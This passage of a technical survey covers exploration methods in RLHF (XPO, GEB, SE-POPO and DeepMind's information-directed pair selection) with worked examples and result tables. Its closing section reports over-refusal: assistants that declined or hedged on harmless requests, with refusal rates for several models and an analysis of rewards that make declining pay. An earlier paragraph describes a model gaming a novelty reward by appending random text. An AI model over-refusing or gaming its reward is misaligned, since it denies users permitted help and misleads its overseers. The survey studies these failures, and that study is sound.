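Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. In the spreadsheet example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 lowers the share of hedges from 72% to 62%, and the reference model still makes gibberish unlikely.

Slocum and colleagues tested an offline version on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. At the same level of variety, it lost less quality than an ordinary DPO model with a raised sampling temperature. On hard school mathematics problems, the more varied model did better than DPO when each had 128 attempts. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most probable answer was usually good enough. The offline version's gains came from varied answers after training, so they don't show that the policy explored better during training.

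A novelty bonus also needs a check on quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes an experiment on school mathematics in which a model earned reward for correct final answers and for responses that differed from one another. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. This did not happen when a reward model scored the whole response.

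*ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when an answer is correct. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to check. It scores five responses from the starting model to set a quality threshold for each prompt, and rewards variety only above that threshold. It also penalises excessive length and switching to another language, two easy ways to make responses look different. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Like MARA's threshold, this one fails when the reward model scores a strange response too highly.

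With either term, people also need to judge what the policy tries, as they did for the robots in 2017. Neither Çağatan and Akgün nor Sun and colleagues collected new comparisons during training, so nothing corrected the reward model when it underrated an unusual but good summary.

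## XPO and its successors: bonuses for uncertain responses

New comparisons correct a reward model only if the policy produces the responses that the reward model misjudges. An optimism bonus makes this more likely. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie, Foster and colleagues added such a bonus to DPO as a single extra term and proved that it can avoid the exponentially many comparisons that passive exploration can require. Other researchers have since found flaws in the theory behind related bonuses and in how these methods pair responses for comparison. The measured gains are mostly a few percentage points, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and no human raters took part in the experiments.

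### Optimism with two replies

A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. Suppose an assistant asked to repair a spreadsheet can either hedge or attempt the repair. It has hedged 400 times for an average reward of 0.6 and attempted the repair 4 times for an average of 0.5. A system that always picks the option with the higher average will never attempt the repair again, even if those four attempts were unlucky and the true average reward for attempting is 0.8.

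Suppose the optimism bonus is 1/√n after n tries. The hedge, after 400 tries, scores 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65, and the attempt, after 4 tries, scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the system makes an attempt. If attempts really are worth only 0.5, their bonus drops below 0.15 after 45 attempts in total, and the system returns to hedging. Over the 41 extra attempts, it loses about 4 units of reward compared with hedging.

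Because RLHF usually relies on comparisons, how much a trial teaches also depends on the other response in the pair.

### Why passive exploration can take exponentially long

Checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. Xie and colleagues therefore hope that human feedback could help a model surpass what people can write themselves, but the model first has to produce something new for people to judge.

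"Exploratory Preference Optimization" proves that passive exploration can fail to find the better response, using an example with only two responses. The better one is worth 1 and the other 0.5, and the reference model gives the better one with a small probability ε. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, gets a judgement of which is better, and refits the policy to all the judgements so far. If both samples are the worse response, the comparison contains no information and adds the same DPO loss for every policy. The policy can then stay at the reference model, which leaves the next round no more likely to sample the better response. After 1/(2ε) rounds, there is still about a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared.

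The KL coefficient β determines how rare a response can be and still be worth learning. A policy that always gives the better response pays a KL penalty of β·ln(1/ε). Xie and colleagues let ε shrink with β so that this penalty is always 1/8, well below the 1/2 gained in reward. A smaller β therefore makes rarer responses worth learning, but these take exponentially longer to find:

| β | Probability of the better response in the reference model | Rounds after which it is still missing with 37% probability |
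|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | about 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

Coefficients this small occur in practice. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* cites values of β of about 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, although the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards.

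The example is a worst case, because comparisons of the common response give the policy no information about the rare one. In a language model, common and rare responses may share words or style, so training on comparisons of common responses can also change the probability of rare ones.

### What XPO adds to the DPO loss

For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log [π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B)/π_ref(B)]).

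The optimal policy under a KL penalty satisfies

β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y) − V

for every response y. Here V is the highest value that any policy can reach on that prompt, counting the reward minus the penalty. The left side therefore works as a reward model contained in the policy, and the DPO loss fits it to people's choices.

For each comparison, XPO adds the term

κ · log π(ỹ),

where ỹ is a response from the reference model and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimises the total, the term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model typically gives. Other responses become more likely, since the probabilities must add up to one.

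Rearranging the equation for the optimal policy shows why this counts as optimism:

V = r(ỹ) − β log [π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)].

For a given reward r(ỹ), a lower probability of ỹ implies a higher V, so the policy behaves as if something better than ỹ were available. In the spreadsheet example with β = 0.1, the optimal policy hedges 72% of the time and V is 0.63. If an attempt were worth 1.0 instead of 0.8, V would rise to 0.73 and the optimal policy would hedge only 26% of the time.

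The DPO loss limits this optimism. If people have compared many attempts with hedges, a policy that overrates attempts predicts their choices badly and the loss rises. The loss hardly changes when there are only a few comparisons, so the bonus has the most effect there. XPO therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty, such as disagreement among several reward models.

In the algorithm that Xie and colleagues analyse, each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference model. They warn that taking both from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration when β is small.

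### XPO's guarantee and first experiment

Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs to come within a distance g of the best possible value grows roughly as

C · log N / g²,

where N is the number of policies that training can choose from. C, the *coverability*, measures how well a single distribution of responses could cover everything those policies might produce. Earlier guarantees for passive exploration depended on how well the reference model itself covers these responses, which can be exponentially worse. In the example with two responses, C is at most 2, so XPO avoids the exponential cost in 1/β.

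The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- People's choices follow the preference formula based on reward differences.
- The optimal policy is one that the model can represent.
- The policies' log probabilities stay within a fixed multiple of 1/β of the reference model's.
- Training finds the policy with the lowest possible loss. Xie and colleagues expect this to get harder as β falls, because the bonus can create local minima.

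The theory gives no value of C for a real language model. One general upper limit is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is far too large to be useful. The full bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, with another model of the same size choosing between two responses. After the third round, XPO scored 29.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3% for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues caution that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain both gains. XPO was slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first round. Exploration may have lowered its scores early on, but noise could also explain the difference.

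The experiment was also a weak test of the theory. Both responses came from the current policy, despite the warning about small β. The experiment set β to 0.1, but the proof of the exponential sample requirement only covers values below about 0.087. The bonus coefficient was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third. Dropping the bonus in the last round makes sense, since there were no later comparisons to benefit from the exploration.

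### A bonus that cancels out

Two similar methods, SELM and VPO, appeared shortly before XPO. Li and colleagues examined a form of bonus that they attribute to both. It trains the reward model to fit people's choices and also to make V as high as possible. This looks like optimism, because among reward models that fit the data equally well, training should prefer the one that promises the most. Li and colleagues prove that under the usual KL penalty the bonus has no effect on which policies training can produce:

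1. For any reward r, the highest achievable value is V = β log Σ π_ref · exp(r/β), where the sum runs over all responses.
2. People's choices depend only on differences between rewards, so one can shift all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount. With a suitable shift, r = β log(π/π_ref), where π is the optimal policy for that reward.
3. Then exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, and the sum becomes Σ π_ref · π/π_ref = Σ π = 1.
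4. The bonus is therefore β log 1 = 0 for every policy, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

The shift in step 2 causes the problem. Adding 10 to every score raises V by 10 but changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. A reward model can therefore have a higher V without favouring any untried response.

Under some other penalties, the same form of bonus discourages exploration. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies in the usual formula, which researchers call reverse KL when they need to distinguish them. Apart from constants, the bonus then becomes

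Σ π_ref · log(π/π_ref),

which is highest when the policy equals the reference model. In the spreadsheet example it is 0 for the reference model, which hedges 95% of the time, and −0.18 for a policy that hedges 72% of the time. The supposed exploration bonus would reward a return to hedging. Li and colleagues prove that the bonus also favours responses that the reference model often gives under the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far two policies differ, and under a wider family of penalties.

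None of this shows that the published systems failed to explore. Li and colleagues' literature review includes XPO among the methods whose theory fails, but XPO's derivation does not use the flawed form. In their analysis, they class the implemented versions of SELM, VPO and XPO as special cases of the corrected bonus.

The implemented versions escape the problem because they measure V relative to the reward of some comparison response ỹ. Adding 10 to every score then changes nothing, and the bonus becomes

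V − r(ỹ) = −β log [π(ỹ)/π_ref(ỹ)].

Maximising this lowers the probability of ỹ, just as XPO's extra term does.

### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues' correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), is a family of bonuses that more strongly favour raising a response's probability the less often earlier policies gave it. Because the distribution of all earlier responses is hard to calculate, they use the reference model instead. Under the usual KL penalty, the bonus is the average, over the reference model's responses, of a function that falls as π rises, such as −π, 1/π or XPO's −log π. For other penalties, the formula changes so that the bonus still favours rare responses.

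Like an entropy bonus, GEB could favour nonsense, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 0 (coherent) to 3 (meaningless). Under the usual KL penalty, responses from the three GEB versions averaged between 1.08 and 1.32, compared with 1.24 for DPO, so the bonus did not noticeably increase nonsense.

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a reward model to choose the better responses. The flawed bonus, included as a baseline, gave results identical to DPO's under the usual KL penalty, as the proof implies. Under forward KL and the Hellinger distance, it did worse than DPO in three of four comparisons.

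GEB's improvement over DPO was small but fairly consistent. Over five runs with the usual KL penalty, the Mistral model's win rate against its starting version was 77.5% with DPO and between 79.6% and 80.6% with GEB, depending on the function. The Llama model's was 72.9% with DPO and between 73.9% and 74.6% with GEB. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of 18 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The repeated runs did not include XPO, SELM or VPO, so the evidence for GEB's advantage over those methods comes from single runs.

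GEB's gains were larger where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve within two attempts, using an automatic checker for feedback. Models trained with DPO solved 23% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts, while those trained with GEB solved between 28% and 29%. In a simulated problem with 1,000 possible responses, where the best was initially rare, DPO settled on an inferior response, but all three GEB versions found the best one.

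In their experiments, Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to responses that had lost a comparison, which gave better results than applying it to all responses. They justify this by saying that the losing responses lie in little-explored regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is applied to, so if that were true, it would discourage exploration of those regions. Some of the gain may instead come from pushing the policy harder away from responses that the reward model scored lower.

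### When comparisons teach too little

Even if a bonus leads the policy to a promising response, comparing that response with a very poor one may reveal little about its value. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential dependence on the reward range to this problem.

Suppose two good responses are worth 5 and 6 and a poor one is worth 0. Under the preference formula, the good responses beat the poor one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes about 2,000 comparisons for each good response. If people compare the good responses directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 20 comparisons are enough to identify it. If the good responses were worth 10 and 11, comparing them directly would still take about 20 comparisons, but comparing each with the poor response would take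 about 300,000 for each good response.

Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, applies its optimism bonus to a response's win rate in comparisons instead of its reward. Because a win rate cannot exceed 100%, ever higher reward estimates add almost nothing to the bonus. SE-POPO also updates the source of the comparison responses in stages, starting with the reference model and then using the policy from the previous stage, so these responses improve along with the policy. After about R stages, where R is the reward range, they are good enough for comparisons to distinguish the best responses.

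With these changes, the bound on the number of comparisons grows as R⁷, whereas XPO's grows roughly as e^(4R). Doubling the range R multiplies the first factor by 128 and squares the second. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are a linear function of known features and requires a very small β.

Chen and colleagues ran a simpler version of SE-POPO because the full bonus requires new responses at every update, which was too slow. Like XPO, this version mainly lowers the probability of the comparison responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, and SE-POPO scored 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. SE-POPO and XPO, which both use a bonus, gave answers about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues suspect that the bonus caused this by making longer responses more attractive.

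They also tested how the choice of opponent affects ordinary DPO. When both responses came from the current policy, the average reward rose from −3.4 after the second round to about 0 after the third. When one response came from the starting model, it rose only from −4.1 to −2.6. (The results table swaps the two third-round figures, judging by the text and the main results.) The policy trained against the starting model was beating it in nearly nine out of ten comparisons, so it had little more to learn from that opponent.

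*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves that a badly chosen pairing can defeat optimism altogether. In the example for VPO, one reply is worth 1 and two others are worth 0, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed set of comparison responses, in this case mostly the best reply. There is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair contains only poor replies:

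1. VPO then has no evidence about how the poor replies compare with the best one, so it optimistically assumes that they are far better.
2. The policy moves almost all its probability to the poor replies.
3. The next pairs again contain only poor replies, which reveals nothing about the best one.

If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds. Without the bonus, a policy that kept its starting probabilities would include the best reply in more than half of its pairs.

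In the example for XPO and SELM, each pair has one response from the policy and one from the reference model, as both methods specify. The reference model nearly always gives a very poor reply. Two rare replies both beat that reply almost every time, so these comparisons cannot show which of the two is better. The proven loss is small, at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64, but it can last for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range. XPO's guarantee allows for this exponential dependence. Neither example exactly matches Xie and colleagues' experiment, which took both responses from the current policy and had no fixed comparison policy.

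The proposed remedy compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and measures optimism relative to the current policy. The total shortfall over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), or T^0.52 when β is 0.1, with no exponential factors. The proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and there is no accompanying experiment.

### Testing without human raters

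It is also uncertain how often a bonus is necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that, under a KL penalty, the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of T if the policy follows the current reward estimates. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues' result, because the logarithmic growth is over time for a fixed β, while the exponential growth they found occurs as β shrinks.

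In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) obtained similar logarithmic growth for many kinds of penalty, using a bonus based on explicit uncertainty estimates. They also proposed a method that doesn't need these estimates and favours responses whose optimal probability is most sensitive to errors in the reward. In simulations with ten possible responses, the second method did best, but sampling without a bonus was competitive. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the more practical objection that earlier bonuses rely on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from limited past data.

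The table shows the final language-model results under the usual KL penalty, each from a single run. "Reward model" means the win rate on held-out prompts, measured by the same reward model that supplied the training preferences.

| Study and model | Judge or benchmark | DPO | XPO | Newer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3% | 29.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Reward model | 78.4% | 79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
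| Li and colleagues, Llama 8B | Reward model | 73.1% | 72.4% | 74.3–75.0% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.7% | – | 24.9–28.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 8B | Reward model | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |

XPO beat DPO in four of five comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Differences this small could be noise in any one study, but their direction is mostly consistent.

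Chen and colleagues defend using the same judge for training and testing because, in real use, people would provide the feedback for both. The argument is weaker when a reward model replaces people, because win rates judged by that same model cannot reveal over-optimisation. AlpacaEval 2 uses a separate judge, so its results are better evidence, but that judge is also a language model.

The proofs assume that people's choices follow the preference formula exactly. A reward model can be designed to satisfy this assumption, but human raters disagree with one another and may find unusual responses especially hard to judge. The proofs also cover policies that change after every comparison for thousands of rounds, whereas each language-model experiment with a reward model had only three rounds.

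## Gemma at Google DeepMind: choosing which responses people compare

Optimism bonuses change what the policy writes. A system can also choose which responses people compare, by sampling more than it needs and asking about the pair it would learn most from. Christiano and colleagues tried this with video clips in 2017 and found no reliable benefit, but researchers at Google DeepMind have had much better results with language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on fewer than 20,000 choices matched one trained offline on 200,000. A larger model simulated all the human choices. Continuous training and a changed update rule contributed to the gain, along with the selection of pairs.

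### First results with a fixed language model

Some of the same researchers had already tested the idea in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), where they trained the reward model but not the language model. Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, an exploration rule picked two, and a simulated rater chose the better one. The reward model learned from these choices. To measure progress, the researchers took the response the reward model scored highest out of 100 new ones, and the simulated rater compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

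For the rules that used uncertainty, the reward model had ten *heads*, small networks that each score a response from the same internal representation of the text. The researchers compared four rules:

- *Passive exploration* picks two responses at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses with a high predicted reward and ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* picks the pair on which the heads' predictions vary most.
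- *Double Thompson sampling* picks a head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws further heads until one has a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a theoretical guarantee for a related method. Infomax started well but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses for comparison whether or not the feedback would help identify the best one. For example, it might refine its estimate of a response already known to be poor.

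One prompt shows how a reward model can settle too early. The simulator preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time, but after 40,000 queries the model trained with Boltzmann exploration still favoured B. The model trained with double Thompson sampling also favoured B at times, but its heads disagreed enough that A remained a candidate, and it ended up favouring A.

### Sixteen responses and a hundred heads

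Asghari and colleagues trained the language model as well, starting from a version of Gemma that had been through supervised fine-tuning. Their main method, information-directed exploration, repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, drawing every token from the five most probable ones.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 heads predict the probability that a rater would prefer the first response to the second.
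3. The system calculates the variance of the 100 predictions and sends the rater the pair with the highest variance.
4. The rater's choices train the reward model and its heads.
5. The updated reward model supplies the rewards for training the policy.

Each head sums the outputs of two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the raters' choices. The trained networks all learn from the same choices, so the heads give similar outputs for familiar kinds of response, while the fixed networks keep their outputs different for unfamiliar ones. These networks add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

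In one example, the prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from foods such as lettuce and cucumbers was positive or negative. Among the 16 responses, the heads' predictions differed least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing the second pair would show which answer raters accept, while comparing the first could show only which wording they prefer. Once the heads have learned which answer raters accept, their predictions converge and the system selects other comparisons. In a reading-comprehension example, the least informative pair consisted of two nearly identical sentences, and the most informative pair gave the same conclusion with different supporting reasons.

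In the spreadsheet example, suppose the policy attempts the repair 5% of the time. Two random responses will include one attempt and one hedge 9.5% of the time, while 16 responses will include at least one attempt 56% of the time. If the heads disagree most about attempts, raters can judge them almost six times as often, even though the policy makes no more of them than before. The gain can't exceed a factor of eight, because the method samples only eight times as many responses. A response that the policy gives once in a million tries will still almost never reach a rater, so the method relies on passive exploration to supply the candidates.

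Step 3 uses infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison between the two. Infomax may waste fewer questions here because the policy generating the candidates keeps improving, so fewer of them are plainly bad.

### A tenfold gain over offline training

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods, using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one choice per prompt.

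| Method | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the rater | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | Policy from the previous round | Random | After every 25,600 choices, retrained from the start |
| Online | Current policy | Random pair from 16 | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Pair with the most disagreement | After every 64 choices |

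They measured how often the simulator preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 1,000 further prompts. All three alternatives beat offline training by a wide margin, and information-directed exploration did best. In one published example, the models had to work out how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that the person would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h. The offline model made an algebra mistake and answered 33.33 km, while the information-directed model correctly answered 50 km.

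The tenfold gain is over offline training, so it includes the benefit of updating the policy continuously. Asghari and colleagues write that online learning and the choice of pairs each brought enormous gains, but they don't quantify the two separately. The gain is also measured only in raters' choices. They report that the online methods generate 32 responses for every choice, compared with four for the offline method. The extra responses are worth generating when human judgements cost much more than computation.

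*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected pairs gave no meaningful improvement in win rate over random ones when four models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained with online DPO. Each round of selection and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. But its rule first chose prompts on which the policy had high entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap in the rewards implied by the policy. The model already has a clear preference on those pairs, whereas the DeepMind rule looks for pairs on which the heads disagree.

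Selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless. With two of the judges, training on random pairs lowered average accuracy on benchmarks of general ability by about 10 and 12 points, while training on selected pairs barely changed it. The selection rule also seems to matter a great deal. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the standard statistical criteria for choosing questions suit preference data poorly, and their own rules needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets.

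### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion choices with offline training. They fitted each method's win rate with the formula

w = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and the constants a and b differ between methods. With 200,000 training prompts and one choice for each, the offline curve has to stretch about 5,000 times beyond the data to reach a billion.

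The result is very sensitive to b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. If b were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments they appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

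### The mid-training collapse and the positive constant

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse partway through training, which they call "tanking". One can go back to a copy of the policy from before the fall, or delay the fall with a lower learning rate, but both gave a worse policy than their own solution. They added a small positive constant ε, the *affirmative nudge*, to every reinforcement signal. For a response Y compared with another response Y′, the policy update becomes

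(p − ½ + ε) · ∇log π(Y) − β · ∇KL(π_anchor ‖ π).

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers Y to Y′, and ∇log π(Y) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes Y more probable. The KL term, summed over the tokens of the response, keeps the policy near an anchor. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's recent parameters, so it slows the policy's changes without keeping it close to the starting model.

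The algorithm uses every pair in both orders, so each response gets its own weight in front of ∇log π. Asghari and colleagues don't give the value of ε, so the table uses an assumed value of 0.05.

| Estimated chance that the better response wins | Weight on the better response, without → with ε | Weight on the worse response, without → with ε |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.40 → +0.45 | −0.40 → −0.35 |
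| 70% | +0.20 → +0.25 | −0.20 → −0.15 |
| 52% | +0.02 → +0.07 | −0.02 → +0.03 |

With the nudge, training suppresses a clearly losing response less strongly, and it reinforces a narrowly losing response instead of suppressing it. The difference between the two responses' weights stays the same, so the policy still learns which response is better.

In the experiment, the nudge prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it works, but research on related methods suggests possible reasons. Asghari and colleagues describe their update as a variant of a method from *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024). That method needs a KL term to learn from rejected responses. Training can lower the log probability of a rejected response without limit, and lowering it doesn't specify which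 other responses should become more likely.

Adding ε to every signal is the same as lowering the baseline, the average reward that an update subtracts. If the responses were a fair sample from the current policy, this would make no difference on average, because

Σ π ∇log π = ∇ Σ π = 0.

The DeepMind algorithm trains on a biased sample of responses. It draws each token from only the five most probable, and its updates use pairs with high disagreement or with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. Training on responses that don't come from the current policy is called *off-policy*, and the baseline does matter in this kind of training. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to imitating responses from an older policy, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a similar pull towards the policy that generated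 the responses. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same change to the baseline from pessimism about the reward model.

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested a lower baseline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They updated the policy that generated the responses only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the average reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower trained more stably.

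Their theory also shows how old responses can cause premature convergence. In the earlier example with botched repairs, the policy hedges 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between good and botched attempts. If training continues long enough on responses from this policy, with the average reward as the baseline, the trained policy gives only the reply with the largest product of probability and advantage. The hedge has the largest product (0.018, compared with 0.011 for the good attempt), so the policy always hedges and the good attempt can't return in later rounds.

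With a baseline 0.1 lower, the same training eliminates botched repairs but keeps good attempts at 4%. If each new policy then generates the next round of responses, the share of good attempts rises to 12%, 32% and 76% in the following rounds.

A lower baseline can have the opposite effect when the responses do come from the current policy. Chung, Thomas and colleagues' *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) studied a choice among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. When the baseline was ½ below its minimum-variance value, the policy committed to one option quickly, and some runs settled on the second-best. When it was ½ above, all 15 runs found the best option. A low baseline reinforces almost anything the policy tries, so a policy that picks a mediocre option several times early on can settle on it permanently.

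The DeepMind algorithm falls between these cases, because it samples new responses for every update but doesn't train on a fair sample of them. Either effect could be stronger. Asghari and colleagues report win rates but not entropy, so their results don't show whether the nudge kept the policy varied or stabilised it in some other way.

### Exploration without a random policy

If a developer serves a policy trained with an entropy bonus, users also get the extra randomness, as in the earlier example where 27 of every 100 got the worse reply. With information-directed exploration, the policy has to be random only when it generates candidates for raters. In the final tests, Asghari and colleagues always took the most probable token, so each prompt had one fixed response. A developer could serve users the same way while raters kept comparing more varied samples. Those samples need some variety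 because the heads' predicted preferences would not differ if all 16 responses were identical.

The main limitation is that the rater was simulated. The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be hard to learn, as people's are. But the simulator turned its scores into choices with the same preference formula that Gemma's reward model assumed, and real raters may not follow that formula. The simulator also determined the final win rates, so they would fall if the policy exploited errors in Gemma's reward model, but not if it exploited errors in the simulator.

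All the prompts were single-turn, so the rater judged each response without seeing how the conversation would continue. A clarifying question can then look worse than an immediate answer, even if it would lead to a better conversation. Asghari and colleagues list longer conversations and agents as future work.

The comparisons also went to a rater, who loses nothing by reading a bad response. The same response could do considerable harm to a user who needs a working spreadsheet, and recommendation services have measured this kind of harm. Infomax selects the pair of responses that will give the system the most information, and one or both may be poor. Double Thompson sampling might serve users better, since each response it shows is normally the one that at least one head scores highest.

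## Chat assistants that learned to decline or hedge

A chat assistant can avoid a lot of bad feedback by declining or hedging, much as the Pong agent avoided losing points by never trying to score. Researchers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*. Early assistants did this often, but some later ones rarely do. Experiments on question answering show that training can stop a model from answering questions it would have got right, and that this can last for thousands of updates. In commercial assistants, though, many refusals may be what developers and raters asked for.

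### From stock replies to rarer refusals

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a stage in Anthropic's early work on assistants when many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A model could probably score well on hostile prompts just by recognising a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

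Crowdworkers who wrote hostile prompts picked the *more harmful* of two responses, because Bai and colleagues wanted to explore the model's weaknesses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. They also noticed that RLHF lowers the policy's entropy, which limits the variety of responses that raters see in the next round. To offset this, they collected comparisons on several saved versions of the model at once.

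Over-refusal was still common in 2023. The usual test for it is XSTest, which has 250 handwritten safe prompts, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* reports that Claude 2.1, released in 2023, wrongly refused 35.1% of these prompts, while its successor Claude 3 Opus refused 9%. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested Meta's models on harmless prompts about demographic groups and measured refusal rates of 6.62% for Llama 2, also from 2023, and 8.61% for the later Llama 3.1. The Claude and Llama figures come from different tests, so they don't show which company's model was more cautious.

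Recent Claude models refuse far less often. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* reports refusal rates on benign requests of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 legitimate election questions. Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of permitted security requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5.

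Progress has been uneven. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 over-refused more than its predecessor on security-related coding requests. Models that accept audio can over-refuse much more. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%.

### When declining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. A model that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by answering. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward favours declining whenever accuracy is below 50%. At 40% accuracy, answering earns −0.2 on average, so the policy learns to decline.

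Answering would earn an average reward of +0.4 if practice raised accuracy to 70%, but a policy that declines 99 times in 100 gets almost no practice. When it samples eight responses per question, 92% of the groups contain no answers. About one group in 370 contains at least two, the minimum needed to compare a right answer with a wrong one.

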